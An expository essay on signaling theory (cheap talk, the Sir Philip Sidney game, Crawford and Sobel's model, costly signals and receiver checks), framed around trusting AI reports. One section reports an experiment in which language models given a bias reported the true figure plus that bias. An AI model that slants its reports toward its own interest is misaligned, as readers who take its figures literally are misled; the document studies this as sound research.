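# Honest signals without cost, and when an AI system's reports can be trusted

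## Why honest signals can be free when interests coincide

Signaling theory is the study of how one party can inform another when the two may want different things. Economists use it to explain why job applicants collect degrees and why advisers sometimes slant their advice. Evolutionary biologists use it to explain alarm calls, courtship displays and the begging of young birds. Its central concern is honesty. A message is useful only if it is correlated with the facts, and a sender who would gain by misleading has a reason to weaken that correlation. The same concern arises when a person reads an AI system's report and must decide whether to act on it or check it first.

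The simplest models have two parties, a sender who knows some fact, called the state, and a receiver who does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver reads it and picks an action. The action and the state together determine what each party gets. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, illustrate this with a case the philosopher David Lewis used in 1969. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston could see how the British army was coming. Paul Revere, who could ready the defenses, could not see this. The sexton signaled with lanterns in the church tower, where one meant "by land" and two meant "by sea".

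In such a model, the sender's strategy assigns a message to every state, and the receiver's strategy assigns an action to every message. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither party gains by changing only its own strategy.

### The puzzle of the free message

Economists call messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and can't be verified by the receiver. Receivers have no obvious reason to believe such messages. Any job applicant can claim to be diligent, and if all of them do, an employer learns nothing from the claim. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, describe how communication breaks down when lying is common, because receivers have no reason to listen and senders then have no reason to talk.

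One way to keep signals honest is to make them costly. Brian Skyrms's chapter *Cheap Talk* gives the example of a Harvard classics degree, which may be irrelevant to the job but is still a reliable sign of intelligence because it is too costly to fake. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a general rule for animals, the handicap principle, that signals are honest because they are costly. Only a peacock in good condition can drag a huge train about, so carrying one shows that the bird is in good condition.

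"Costly" can mean two things, and conflating them has caused much confusion. Equilibrium cost is what an honest sender incurs for the signal it sends. Deviation cost is what a sender would incur for sending a signal other than the honest one. For example, a witness under oath risks prison for lying but incurs no cost for telling the truth. Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, credit a line of models, including one by Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), with showing that honesty depends on deviation cost rather than equilibrium cost. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, reject the handicap principle outright, partly on these grounds.

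All of that applies to senders who could gain by lying. When sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender's signals can be honest without either cost.

### The argument from common interest

Here, a sender and receiver have a common interest if they agree, in every state, on which action by the receiver is best, even if their payoffs differ.

Suppose the receiver believes every message and takes the action that is best for itself in the reported state. If the sender tells the truth, the receiver takes its best action for the true state, which is also the sender's favorite because their interests coincide. A lie either changes nothing or leads the receiver to an action that is no better for the sender, so the sender has no reason to lie. The receiver, in turn, gains nothing by doubting a truthful sender. Truthful reporting and belief therefore form an equilibrium, even though the signals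 are free.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, puts the condition in one line. Write θ for the true state, a_R(θ) for the action the receiver would choose if it knew θ, and u_S for the sender's payoff. If the receiver has a single best action in each state, an equilibrium that reveals every state exists exactly when

u_S(a_R(θ), θ) ≥ u_S(a_R(θ′), θ) for all states θ and θ′.

The left side is the sender's payoff from reporting the true state θ, and the right side is its payoff from reporting θ′ instead. When interests coincide, a_R(θ) is the sender's favorite action in state θ, so the inequality holds automatically. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size, so the sender can have far more at stake than the receiver. The argument assumes there are enough different messages to distinguish the states that require different actions.

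Wolitzky notes that cheap talk is useless at the other extreme, when one party's gain is always the other's loss. It is also useless when the sender wants a "yes" whatever the true state is, as a job applicant does. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel built their 1982 model for the cases in between.

Lewis's game is the simplest version of the argument, with two states, two signals and two acts. Sexton and Revere each get 1 if the defense fits the attack and 0 if it does not. Each man has four possible strategies. If the two routes are equally likely, both men get the same average payoff for each pair of strategies, as follows.

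| Sexton's rule | Revere: one → land, two → sea | Revere: one → sea, two → land | Revere: always land | Revere: always sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land → one, sea → two | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Land → two, sea → one | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always one | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always two | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The famous code is at the top left. If the sexton abandons it while Revere keeps to it, the sexton's payoff drops to ½ if he always hangs the same number of lanterns, and to 0 if he swaps the signals. Revere faces the same losses if he alone abandons the code. The reversed code works just as well because, as Lewis argued, convention gives the lanterns their meaning.

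### A chick and its parent

Few real pairs have identical payoffs, and the biologist John Maynard Smith's 1991 Sir Philip Sidney game does not assume them. The game is named after the wounded Elizabethan who is said to have given his water to another soldier. In the version biologists usually discuss, a chick knows whether it is hungry but its parent does not. The chick may beg, and the parent then decides whether to give it food.

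*Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1997) gives the payoffs when a parent can either eat some food or give it to its chick. Whoever eats the food has fitness 1. A parent that gives it away has fitness 1 − d. A chick that doesn't get the food has fitness 1 − a if it is hungry and 1 − b if it is already well fed, where b is smaller than a. Evolution favors behavior that raises an individual's inclusive fitness, which is its own fitness plus k times its relative's, where k is their relatedness. For a parent and its offspring, k = 1/2. In this example, d = 0.2 and begging doesn't lower the chick's fitness.

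The chick would lose an amount of fitness, x, if it went without the food. Getting the food prevents that loss but reduces its parent's fitness by 0.2, and half of that reduction counts against the chick. The chick's net gain is x − 0.1, so it does better with the food only if x is more than 0.1.

The parent loses the full 0.2 by giving and gets back half of x, for a net gain of x/2 − 0.2, which is positive only if x is more than 0.4.

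For honest begging to be stable, the chick and the parent must both gain from the transfer when the chick is hungry, so a must be above the higher of their two thresholds, 0.4. Both must lose from it when the chick is fed, so b must be below the lower threshold, 0.1. Bergstrom and Lachmann's general conditions, with c for the cost of the signal, are a > c + kd > b for the chick and a > d/k > b for the parent. Setting c to zero gives the same two thresholds.

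With a = 0.8 and b = 0.05, the inclusive fitnesses come out like this:

| Outcome | Chick | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry chick gets the food | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Hungry chick goes without | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Fed chick gets the food | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Fed chick goes without | 1.45 | 1.475 |

No row has equal payoffs, and a hungry chick has far more at stake (0.70) than its parent (0.20), but the two agree on what should happen in each state. Begging does not itself lower the chick's payoff, but a fed chick that begged would end up with 1.40 instead of 1.45 because the parent would respond by doing the wrong thing.

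Free begging cannot be fully honest when b lies between the two thresholds. If b is 0.3, for example, a fed chick gains 0.2 from the food while its parent loses 0.05 by giving it, so every chick would beg. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that a believable signal must then cost at least b − kd, here 0.2, which is exactly what a fed chick would gain by lying. When b is under 0.1, the formula gives a negative number, so a fed chick has nothing to gain by lying and the signal can be free. The width of the range between the thresholds depends on relatedness. At k = 1/4 the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.8, while at k = 1 they meet at 0.2 and the conflict disappears.

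It matters a good deal whether honest signals are free, because costly ones can leave both parties worse off than no signaling at all. Bergstrom and Lachmann also examined a version of the game in which need varies continuously, fitnesses are uniformly distributed and every level of need has its own signal. In this version, costly honest signaling makes both parties worse off when their relatedness is below about 0.816. Parents and offspring have a relatedness of 1/2, well below that threshold.

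In a 1997 recording, Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, Maynard Smith recalled that he built the game as a simple illustration of Zahavi's idea and found that it produced reliable cost-free signals, a result he thought "sort of obvious" in hindsight. The logic does not depend on kinship. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that it also applies to a mated pair, since each partner has a stake in the other's survival.

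### Getting to the honest equilibrium

So an honest equilibrium exists. Whether two parties, or a whole population, will ever arrive at it is another matter.

Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. In the lantern game, suppose the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always guards the land route. Both average ½, and neither can do better by changing alone, because Revere ignores the lanterns and would learn nothing from a signal that never varies. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, note that the Sidney game also has equilibria without communication for all parameter values. If the chick in the table above is hungry half the time and never begs, the parent's best policy is to give it the food every time. The chick then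 averages 1.40 and the parent 1.30. Both would do better with honest begging, which would bring the chick 1.425 and the parent about 1.39.

Evolution doesn't always weed out such poor arrangements, even though perfect codes work best. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, reviews what happens when strategies that do better than average spread through a population. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mix of strategies ends in a perfect code. But if one state is much more common than the other, some populations end up always acting as if the common state holds and ignoring signals.

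With three states, even equally likely ones, the sender and receiver can also get stuck in partial pooling, where several states share one signal. In Skyrms's example, the sender uses one signal for state 1 and another for both state 2 and state 3, and the receiver responds to the shared signal with the act that suits state 3. A third signal goes unused. It could separate the two pooled states, but if the sender tries it in state 2, the receiver still responds with the act for state 3. The receiver gains nothing by changing its response to the unused signal, because that signal never arrives. To fix the problem, the sender and receiver must both change at once. Until they do, the receiver chooses the right act two times in three. In simulations, a non-negligible share of starting populations ends up at such equilibria, and random mutation helps only some of them escape.

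Small losses from sending or attending to signals can make a lack of communication even more stable. Skyrms describes a case with two states, the less common of which occurs a third of the time. Sending one of the signals reduces the sender's payoff by 0.3, and attending to signals reduces the receiver's by 0.1, compared with a payoff of 1 for the right act. Ignoring signals is then an equilibrium, and anyone who departs from it does worse, so a few individuals who started to communicate would die out.

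Populations can also get stuck with needlessly costly signals, so a costly signal doesn't prove that the parties' interests conflict. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, show that costly signaling can be an equilibrium even when the two parties' interests are identical. In a simple example from Skyrms, each signal is free in one state and costs 0.3 in the other, and the population uses each signal in the state where it costs 0.3. A sender that switches alone saves 0.3 but loses 1 because the receiver misreads it.

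*Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) reports a computer experiment in which reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and reward, played the Sidney game. Most pairs ended with no signal and the resource given anyway. This adds only weak evidence that pairs settle on silence, because the would-be recipient in each run was either always in need or never in need, so the donor had nothing to learn from a signal.

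### Honest and wrong

If the parties reach the honest equilibrium, the receiver learns what the sender believes, which may differ from the actual state. Skyrms also considers senders who share the receiver's interest completely but sometimes misidentify what they see. Their reports are honest but sometimes inaccurate, and common interest does not correct the errors, so a receiver can have good reason to check a report even when the sender's motives are beyond doubt.

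Even small errors can matter. Suppose the sexton misreads the British movements one night in ten, and the British come by land 95 percent of the time. Two lanterns will appear on 14 percent of nights: 4.5 percent when the attack is by sea and the sexton reads it correctly, and 9.5 percent when it is by land and he misreads it. On seeing two lanterns, Revere should still put the chance of a sea attack at only about a third. His best course is to defend the land route whatever the signal, even though the sexton always reports honestly.

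## What partial conflict of interest does to free messages

A sender whose interests differ slightly from the receiver's has a reason to mislead on purpose, whereas the sexton can mislead Revere only by mistake. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard answer to how much a free message can still convey when interests differ in this way.

In the simplest version of their model, the state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver chooses an action a and loses (a − θ)², so it wants the action to equal θ. The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants the action to equal θ + b. The bias b (unrelated to the fed chick's b) is the gap between the actions they prefer, and both know it. For example, a department head may know what fraction of a fund the department needs, while the manager who divides the fund does not. The manager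 wants to grant exactly that fraction, and the head wants b more.

### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose b is 0.12 and the manager believes every figure. A head whose department needs 0.40 will ask for 0.52 and get it. If the manager learns to subtract 0.12 from every request, the head will add 0.24 instead.

No code solves the problem. If a code reveals every state, then one message leads the manager to grant 0.40 and another leads to 0.52. A head who needs 0.40 prefers to send the second. The same argument rules out full honesty for any bias above zero.

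The result that any bias rules out full honesty depends on the state varying continuously. Wolitzky gives an example with only four possible states, 0, ¼, ½ and ¾, and a bias of 3/16. In state 0, telling the truth leaves the action 3/16 below what the sender wants, while claiming ¼ puts it only 1/16 too high, so the sender lies. But if the bias were less than ⅛, half the gap between states, even the smallest lie would leave the action further from what the sender wants than the truth would, and full honesty would be an equilibrium. A small bias is therefore less of a threat to a report that picks one of a few well-separated answers than to one that gives a figure on a fine scale.

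### Why only intervals get through

In the continuous case, if one message leads the receiver to choose action a and another leads it to choose a higher action, a′, the sender prefers whichever action is closer to θ + b. It therefore switches from a to a′ at a single state t, where t + b is halfway between them. The states leading to any one action thus form an unbroken interval, and the sender can convey only which interval the state is in.

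The number of intervals is finite. Suppose two neighboring intervals meet at state t, the receiver chooses action a for the lower one and a′ for the upper one, and the sender's ideal action is always b above the state. At t the sender is indifferent between a and a′, so the sender's ideal action, t + b, is halfway between them. The receiver chooses a only for states up to t, so a is at most t, which puts it at least b below the halfway point. Since a′ is equally far above that point, the two actions are at least 2b apart, and only finitely many actions with that spacing fit in a bounded range.

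The lengths of the intervals follow from the same condition. When the receiver learns only that the state is in some interval, its best action is the midpoint. If the interval below the cut has length L and the one above has length L′, the two midpoints are t − L/2 and t + L′/2. Halfway between them is t + (L′ − L)/4. This must equal t + b, so

L′ = L + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. With N intervals, these increases add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must be less than 1 for the intervals to fit on the scale. Two intervals therefore fit only if b is below ¼, and otherwise babbling is the only equilibrium.

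When b is 0.12, at most two intervals fit. Their lengths are 0.26 and 0.74, so the cut falls at 0.26. In effect, the department head can say "low" or "high", and the manager grants 0.13 for "low" and 0.63 for "high". A head who needs 0.26 would like 0.38, which is halfway between the two grants, and so doesn't care which message to send.

The manager's average squared error within an interval of length L is L²/12. Weighting each interval by its length gives an expected loss of (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. With no information, the manager would always grant 0.5, and the expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

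An even split at 0.5 would reduce the loss to 0.021, but it would not be stable. The manager would grant 0.25 or 0.75, and every head who needed more than 0.38 would say "high". If the manager adjusted to that, the grants would drop to 0.19 and 0.69 and the cutoff would move to 0.32, then to 0.29, and so on toward 0.26. With the cutoff at 0.26, "low" is fairly precise, because a head who wants more money has little reason to say it falsely, while "high" covers almost three quarters of the scale.

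Smaller biases allow finer reports. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, list the most informative equilibrium for several values of b:

| Bias b | Intervals | Cuts | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sender's loss if it always revealed the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
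| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |

A small conflict of interest causes a disproportionately large loss of accuracy. With a bias of 0.01, the receiver's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.057, nearly six times the bias.

### The sender pays too

In every row, the sender's loss is the receiver's loss plus b². The receiver knows about the bias and allows for it, so its errors within each interval average zero. The sender therefore never raises the average action. The action still misses the sender's target by b on average, and the lost precision adds as much to the sender's loss as to the receiver's.

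If the sender could bind itself in advance to reveal the state, it would lose only b². At b = 0.12, that would cut its loss from 0.0496 to 0.0144. A promise alone would not be enough, because once the sender saw the state, it would again want the action to be b higher. Economists call the study of senders who can bind themselves Bayesian persuasion. Wolitzky notes that commitment makes more outcomes possible because each message no longer has to be in the sender's interest when it is sent.

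Besides the equilibrium with the finest set of intervals, there are coarser ones, down to babbling. Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain assumptions, both parties prefer the finest one before the sender learns the state. Once the sender knows the state, it may prefer a coarser one. For example, when b = 0.12, a head who needs 0.25 would like 0.37, and so would rather get 0.5 under babbling than 0.13 after reporting "low".

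Wolitzky credits Chen, Kartik and Sobel with an argument for expecting the finest equilibrium. Everyone knows that the sender wants a higher action, so a confession that the state is 0 should be believable. Under babbling, a head who needs nothing gets 0.5 but wants only 0.12, and would do better to confess and get 0. With two intervals, the head already gets 0.13 and has no reason to confess. In the uniform case with squared losses, the finest equilibrium is the only one in which a sender in the lowest state has no reason to confess.

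### Other kinds of disagreement

A constant upward bias on a single scale is a special case. When there is more than one thing to report, even a sender who always wants a "yes" can sometimes be informative. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller can credibly say which is better, though praise for both would mean nothing, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from ½ to ⅔. The seller gains nothing by naming the wrong one, since the buyer would be just as likely to buy it. This honesty is fragile because the seller is indifferent between the two messages, so a slightly larger profit on one good could determine which one the seller recommends.

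In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez used randomly generated games to study more generally how common interest matters. Each game had three equally likely states, three free signals and three acts, with payoffs drawn at random from 0 to 99. They measured common interest by comparing how the two parties ranked the acts in each state, on a scale from 0 (always reversed) to 1 (always the same). They searched 1,500 games at each level of common interest for an equilibrium in which the receiver acts on informative signals.

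The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. It did not reach 100 percent even when the rankings were identical, because in about one game in nine the same act is best in every state and there is nothing useful to report. At the other end, a few games had informative equilibria even though the rankings were completely reversed. The paper gives a simplified example, in which each cell shows the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

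| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In state 1, each party's favorite act is the other's least favorite, but both do nearly as well with act 1. The difficulty is to stop the receiver from switching to act 3 once it knows that the state is 1. The sender manages this by being ambiguous. It sends one signal in state 1, another in state 3, and either of the two with equal probability in state 2. A third of the time, then, the first signal comes from state 2, where act 3 would give the receiver nothing. Act 1 earns the receiver 4.67 on average after that signal and act 3 earns only 4, so the receiver settles for the compromise. (It answers the other signal with act 2 two thirds of the time and with act 3 otherwise.)

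Reversed rankings thus involve less conflict than zero-sum games, in which one party's gain always equals the other's loss, and the result does not extend to those games. The equilibrium in the example is also fragile, because the receiver could ignore the signals and do equally well.

A follow-up, *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015), suggests that evolution would not find such equilibria. It simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, with 1,000 random starting points for each of 1,500 games at every level of common interest. The share of runs in which communication evolved had a 0.999 correlation with the share of games that had informative equilibria in the earlier study. With reversed rankings, communication survived in a few runs, but none of these settled at an informative equilibrium. Most cycled, as receivers exploited whatever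 the signals revealed and senders then changed the code to exploit the receivers' new habits. When the simulations included mutation, communication under reversed rankings disappeared.

### People reveal more than they should

Laboratory experiments support the main prediction, that less information gets through as preferences diverge. Cai and Wang (2006) found this in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, where they had people play Crawford and Sobel's game. But senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. Average payoffs were still close to the theory's predictions.

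Senders may be more truthful than the theory predicts because they dislike lying, or because they don't reason as far ahead as it assumes. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They found that most of the truth-telling was the best response to what the senders believed, which suggests that much of it didn't require them to give anything up for honesty. But receivers can't count on this truthfulness in every setting. In the experiment Minozzi and Woon (2016) report in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private preferences competed for a receiver's attention. The senders exaggerated consistently, and more so over time.

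### Senders that learn by trial and reward

Simple learning programs can come closer to the theory than people do. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two such programs play up to ten million rounds of a version of the game with a finite number of states. Each program kept a running estimate of the reward from each choice and experimented less over time. The pairs converged to equilibrium, and their messages became less informative as the bias grew. At intermediate biases, the messages conveyed as much information as in either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one.

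*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a learning sender whose receiver always knows the sender's current habits and responds optimally to them. When interests are aligned, such a sender does not get stuck in babbling. If it uses some message slightly more often in one state, the receiver's response to that message moves toward that state. This rewards the sender for using the message there, and the habit grows. The researchers prove that any policy the sender settles on must achieve a minimum share of the gain that full honesty would bring over no information. That minimum is 98 percent in their baseline case, which has 21 states, and it approaches 100 percent as the number of states grows.

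Even with no conflict of interest, a learning sender comes to exaggerate, and part of the possible gain is lost. The sender must sometimes try messages at random, so the receiver chooses an action a little closer to the middle of the scale than each message suggests. When the state is near either end, the sender can correct for this by reporting something more extreme. The receiver then discounts extreme reports further, and states near the ends become hard to tell apart. In 1,000 simulations that began with full honesty, the sender always drifted away from it and ended with between 98.5 and 99.7 percent of the possible gain. Reducing the random experimentation very slowly nearly always led to full honesty instead.

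Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender never settles on any equilibrium if its bias is more than half the gap between neighboring states. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one or more vague messages for the highest states. It gave almost every lower state its own message but constantly changed the code, reusing for each state a message it had previously used for a higher one. The receiver kept up with the changes, and both parties did better than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria.

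That result depends heavily on the receiver's perfect knowledge of the code. A person who reads an algorithm's advice may take a while to notice that the meaning of "high" has changed, and the researchers conjecture that a receiver who lags behind would get less information.

### Language models that add their bias

Large language models are trained, mostly on human text, before they play the game. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used eight of them as senders, in 39,569 calls. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state, the bias and the sender's aim, and asked it for one short message to the receiver.

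The models typically stated the true number plus their bias instead of reporting an interval. With a bias of 0.01 and a true number of 0.40, for example, a model would answer 0.41. At that bias, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. The results were similar whether the prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff or stressed honesty.

Such a report is false if the receiver takes it literally, but it reveals everything to a receiver who subtracts the bias. The researchers measured how much of the uncertainty about the state the messages removed, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. These averages leave out one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often:

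| Bias b | Information in the models' messages | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

An inability to work out the equilibrium does not fully explain this openness. When a prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have recalled the formula from their training data instead of working it out. When the prompt instead stated more intervals than are possible, only Gemini 3.5 Flash named intervals from the true equilibrium with any regularity, in 9 to 35 percent of its messages.

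Vagueness would have lowered the models' payoff, so the results are not evidence that they put honesty above it. The researchers fitted the receiver, a statistical procedure, to each model's messages, so it learned to undo the exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.0144 by revealing the state and 0.0496 by reporting only the interval. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their experiment cannot show what the models would do if vagueness gave them a higher payoff.

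## How free signals can stay honest despite conflict

In Crawford and Sobel's game, lying has no penalty of its own, and the sender cares only about how the receiver responds. If lying does have a penalty, a sender with a reason to mislead may tell the truth instead, and the honest signal may still be free.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that honest signals can be free at equilibrium even when interests conflict and the sender's quality or need varies continuously. Biologists already knew that signals could be free when interests coincide, and that honest signals could be almost free in games with a few distinct states, but they thought that continuous variation made a substantial equilibrium cost unavoidable.

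### A steep price for exaggeration

In the simplest model, senders vary in quality, and each would like to seem better than it is. A sender can claim any quality up to its true one for free, but dies if it claims more. Understating its quality would give up some benefit and save nothing, so every sender reveals its true quality at no cost.

The penalty need not be lethal. Suppose the sender gains 1 for each unit of perceived quality and loses 2 for each unit of exaggeration. If it overstates its quality by 0.1, it gains 0.1 and loses 0.2, so honesty is still best.

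Real costs may rise more smoothly. Write D for the cost of claiming quality s when the true quality is q, and B for the benefit of being believed. The honest claim can be the sender's best choice only if, at s = q,

∂D/∂s = ∂B/∂s.

This condition determines how fast the cost must rise at the honest signal, but not how high the cost is there. In the example, the slope must reach 1 at the truth, and the more abruptly it rises, the lower the cost to an honest sender. If the slope climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over the last 0.2 of the scale below the truth, an honest sender's cost is 0.1. If it makes the same climb over the last 0.01, the cost is only 0.005.

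Lachmann and colleagues used this idea to rebuild two models that had seemed to show that honest signals must be costly. In Alan Grafen's 1990 model, a male advertises his quality to a possible mate. With a suitable cost curve, the equilibrium cost fell below 0.01. In Charles Godfray's 1991 model, a chick begs for a variable amount of food. At the amount best for the parent, extra food would still raise the chick's inclusive fitness at a rate of 0.04 per unit, so the chick has a reason to exaggerate. The new cost curve is almost flat below the honest signal and rises at nearly 0.08 per unit above it. Honest begging then costs less than 0.001, while the food is worth at least 0.84 to the chick.

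Godfray had assumed that a given signal has the same cost for every chick, whatever its condition. The cost curve then cannot start rising at each chick's own honest signal. It has to rise across the whole range of signals, so the chicks that beg hardest bear the full increase. Lachmann and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable if the main danger of begging is that it attracts predators. Honest signals can therefore be free despite conflict, but this is not guaranteed, and in their models it requires a penalty that depends on the truth as well as on the message.

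### The peacock and the sparrow

Receivers can punish false signals if they can find out the truth. Lachmann and colleagues illustrate this with the black bib of the male house sparrow, which textbooks describe as a badge of fighting ability. The feathers take few resources to grow. A rival that doubts a badge can test it by coming closer or starting a fight, and other sparrows attack birds that bluff.

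A peahen cannot test a male's genetic quality when she chooses him. It shows up only in the health of his offspring, long afterward, so she cannot punish a bluff. For the display to stay honest, producing it must therefore do a poor-quality male more harm than good.

Lachmann and colleagues use this comparison to predict low-cost signals where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals otherwise. Among people, they expect costly signals when the encounter is one-time, when nobody can verify the quality being signaled, or when a liar would gain more from the lie than they would likely lose through punishment.

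The house sparrow and the peacock are better as illustrations than as evidence. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 published and six unpublished studies of house sparrows and concluded that the bib is at best a weak and unreliable sign of dominance. The unpublished studies showed essentially no relationship between the two. *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status* (Sánchez-Tójar and D'Amelio, 2026) treats the wider question of such badges in animals as still open. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) cites measurements showing that the peacock's train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster.

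Penalties from receivers suit language particularly well, because receivers can punish a sender for what a whole sentence means. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a relative for food using a vocabulary of six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". If costs were attached to single words, "two" would have to be costly enough to stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two, but that would make it too costly for anyone who wanted two apples. The relative can avoid this problem by punishing false requests instead.

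Receivers can also choose which falsehoods to punish. If a used-car dealer says a car gets 30 miles per gallon and it gets 20, the buyer may sue. If the dealer had said 10, the buyer would have no complaint, though the claim would be just as false. Such penalties rise steeply in the direction the sender is tempted to lie and stay flat in the other, which keeps senders honest with little or no penalty for honest claims.

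### How much checking is enough

A receiver can keep senders honest without checking every report. Suppose that a lie gains the sender 2 and that the penalty for a caught lie is 20. If the receiver checks one report in ten at random, the expected penalty for lying equals the gain. If it checks more often, a sender who lies loses on average. Honest senders lose nothing, however often the receiver checks them.

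Honest senders can be sure of avoiding penalties only if the checks are never wrong. When others impose the penalty, they act on what they think the sender did, so an honest sender can be punished because of a misreading. Lachmann and colleagues note that if sparrows often misread badges, costly fights will be common even when every badge is honest. Such errors round off the cost curve's sharp corner at the truth.

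Suppose a check wrongly condemns one honest report in twenty and misses one lie in twenty. The receiver must now check one report in nine to cancel the gain from lying, and honest senders lose 0.11 per report on average. A harsher penalty would not reduce this loss, because the receiver could check less often but each mistaken conviction would bring a larger penalty, and the two effects cancel out. More accurate checks would reduce it. If both error rates fell to one in a hundred, honest senders would lose only 0.02 per report. This is why Lachmann and colleagues expect penalties from receivers to favor precise and careful language.

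### Who keeps checking?

Lachmann and colleagues argue that penalties imposed by receivers should also last longer than costs built into a signal, because senders can't reduce the penalties and receivers are unlikely to have a reason to. When the cost is built in, senders gain by finding less costly ways to produce the signal, which can eventually undermine its honesty.

But receivers lose something each time they check, so they have a reason to stop. Suppose that a receiver loses 1 point by checking a report and 50 by believing a lie. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least one report in fifty is a lie. If the threat of checks has made everyone honest, a receiver that considers only its own losses will stop checking, and lying will become worthwhile again. The two sides balance when receivers check one report in ten and one report in fifty is a lie. Doubling the penalty would halve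 the amount of checking at that point but leave the share of lies unchanged, because that share depends on the receiver's losses. Making checks less burdensome for the receiver would lower the share of lies.

A receiver can avoid this trap by committing itself in advance to a rate of checking, as a tax office does if it must audit a fixed share of returns. It may also have reason to check for honest mistakes. If one report in fifty contains one, checking is worth the effort even when nobody lies. Lachmann and colleagues left the general problem open, writing that their argument still needed a formal explanation of why enforcement would itself be stable.

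A similar standoff appears in the Sir Philip Sidney game when begging costs too little to deter every fed chick. Kane and Zollman examine the result, which they call a hybrid equilibrium. In the earlier case, a fed chick loses 0.3 without the food, and full honesty requires begging to cost at least 0.2. Suppose it costs 0.1 instead, and one chick in ten is hungry. If only hungry chicks begged, parents would feed every beggar, and fed chicks would start begging too. If all chicks begged, parents would stop responding, and begging would no longer be worth its cost.

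At the balance point, 44 percent of fed chicks beg and parents feed half of all beggars. Begging still carries some information, since one in five begging chicks is hungry, compared with one in ten of all chicks. Only the hungry chicks benefit from this, because the parent does equally well whether or not it feeds beggars.

Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 randomly generated games that offered both a low-cost signal and one costly enough for full honesty. In the vast majority of games, populations were more likely to reach the hybrid equilibrium than full honesty. The hybrid became hard to reach when the low-cost signal cost almost nothing. In this game, low costs can thus produce partial honesty, but a signal that costs nothing for either honest or dishonest senders does not.

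### The case against the handicap principle

If honesty depends on deviation cost, the handicap principle fails as a general rule. Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that the principle became accepted largely because biologists misread Grafen's model. In that model, a slightly larger display costs a high-quality male less than it costs a low-quality one, so high-quality males display more. Each male invests only as much as benefits him, and waste does not keep him honest. Penn and Számadó add that differences in benefit can also keep signals honest. In the Sidney game, for example, begging costs hungry and fed chicks the same, but the food is worth more to a hungry chick.

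*The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) offers another explanation for displays that are both costly and honest. An animal's fitness is roughly its mating success multiplied by its survival, so it does badly if it neglects either. Animals with more resources therefore tend to put more into both display and survival, which makes signal size correlate with quality.

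Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi still describe the principle as demonstrated in theory and by an experiment with blue jays, in which honesty persisted when the cost of signaling was high and disappeared when it was low.

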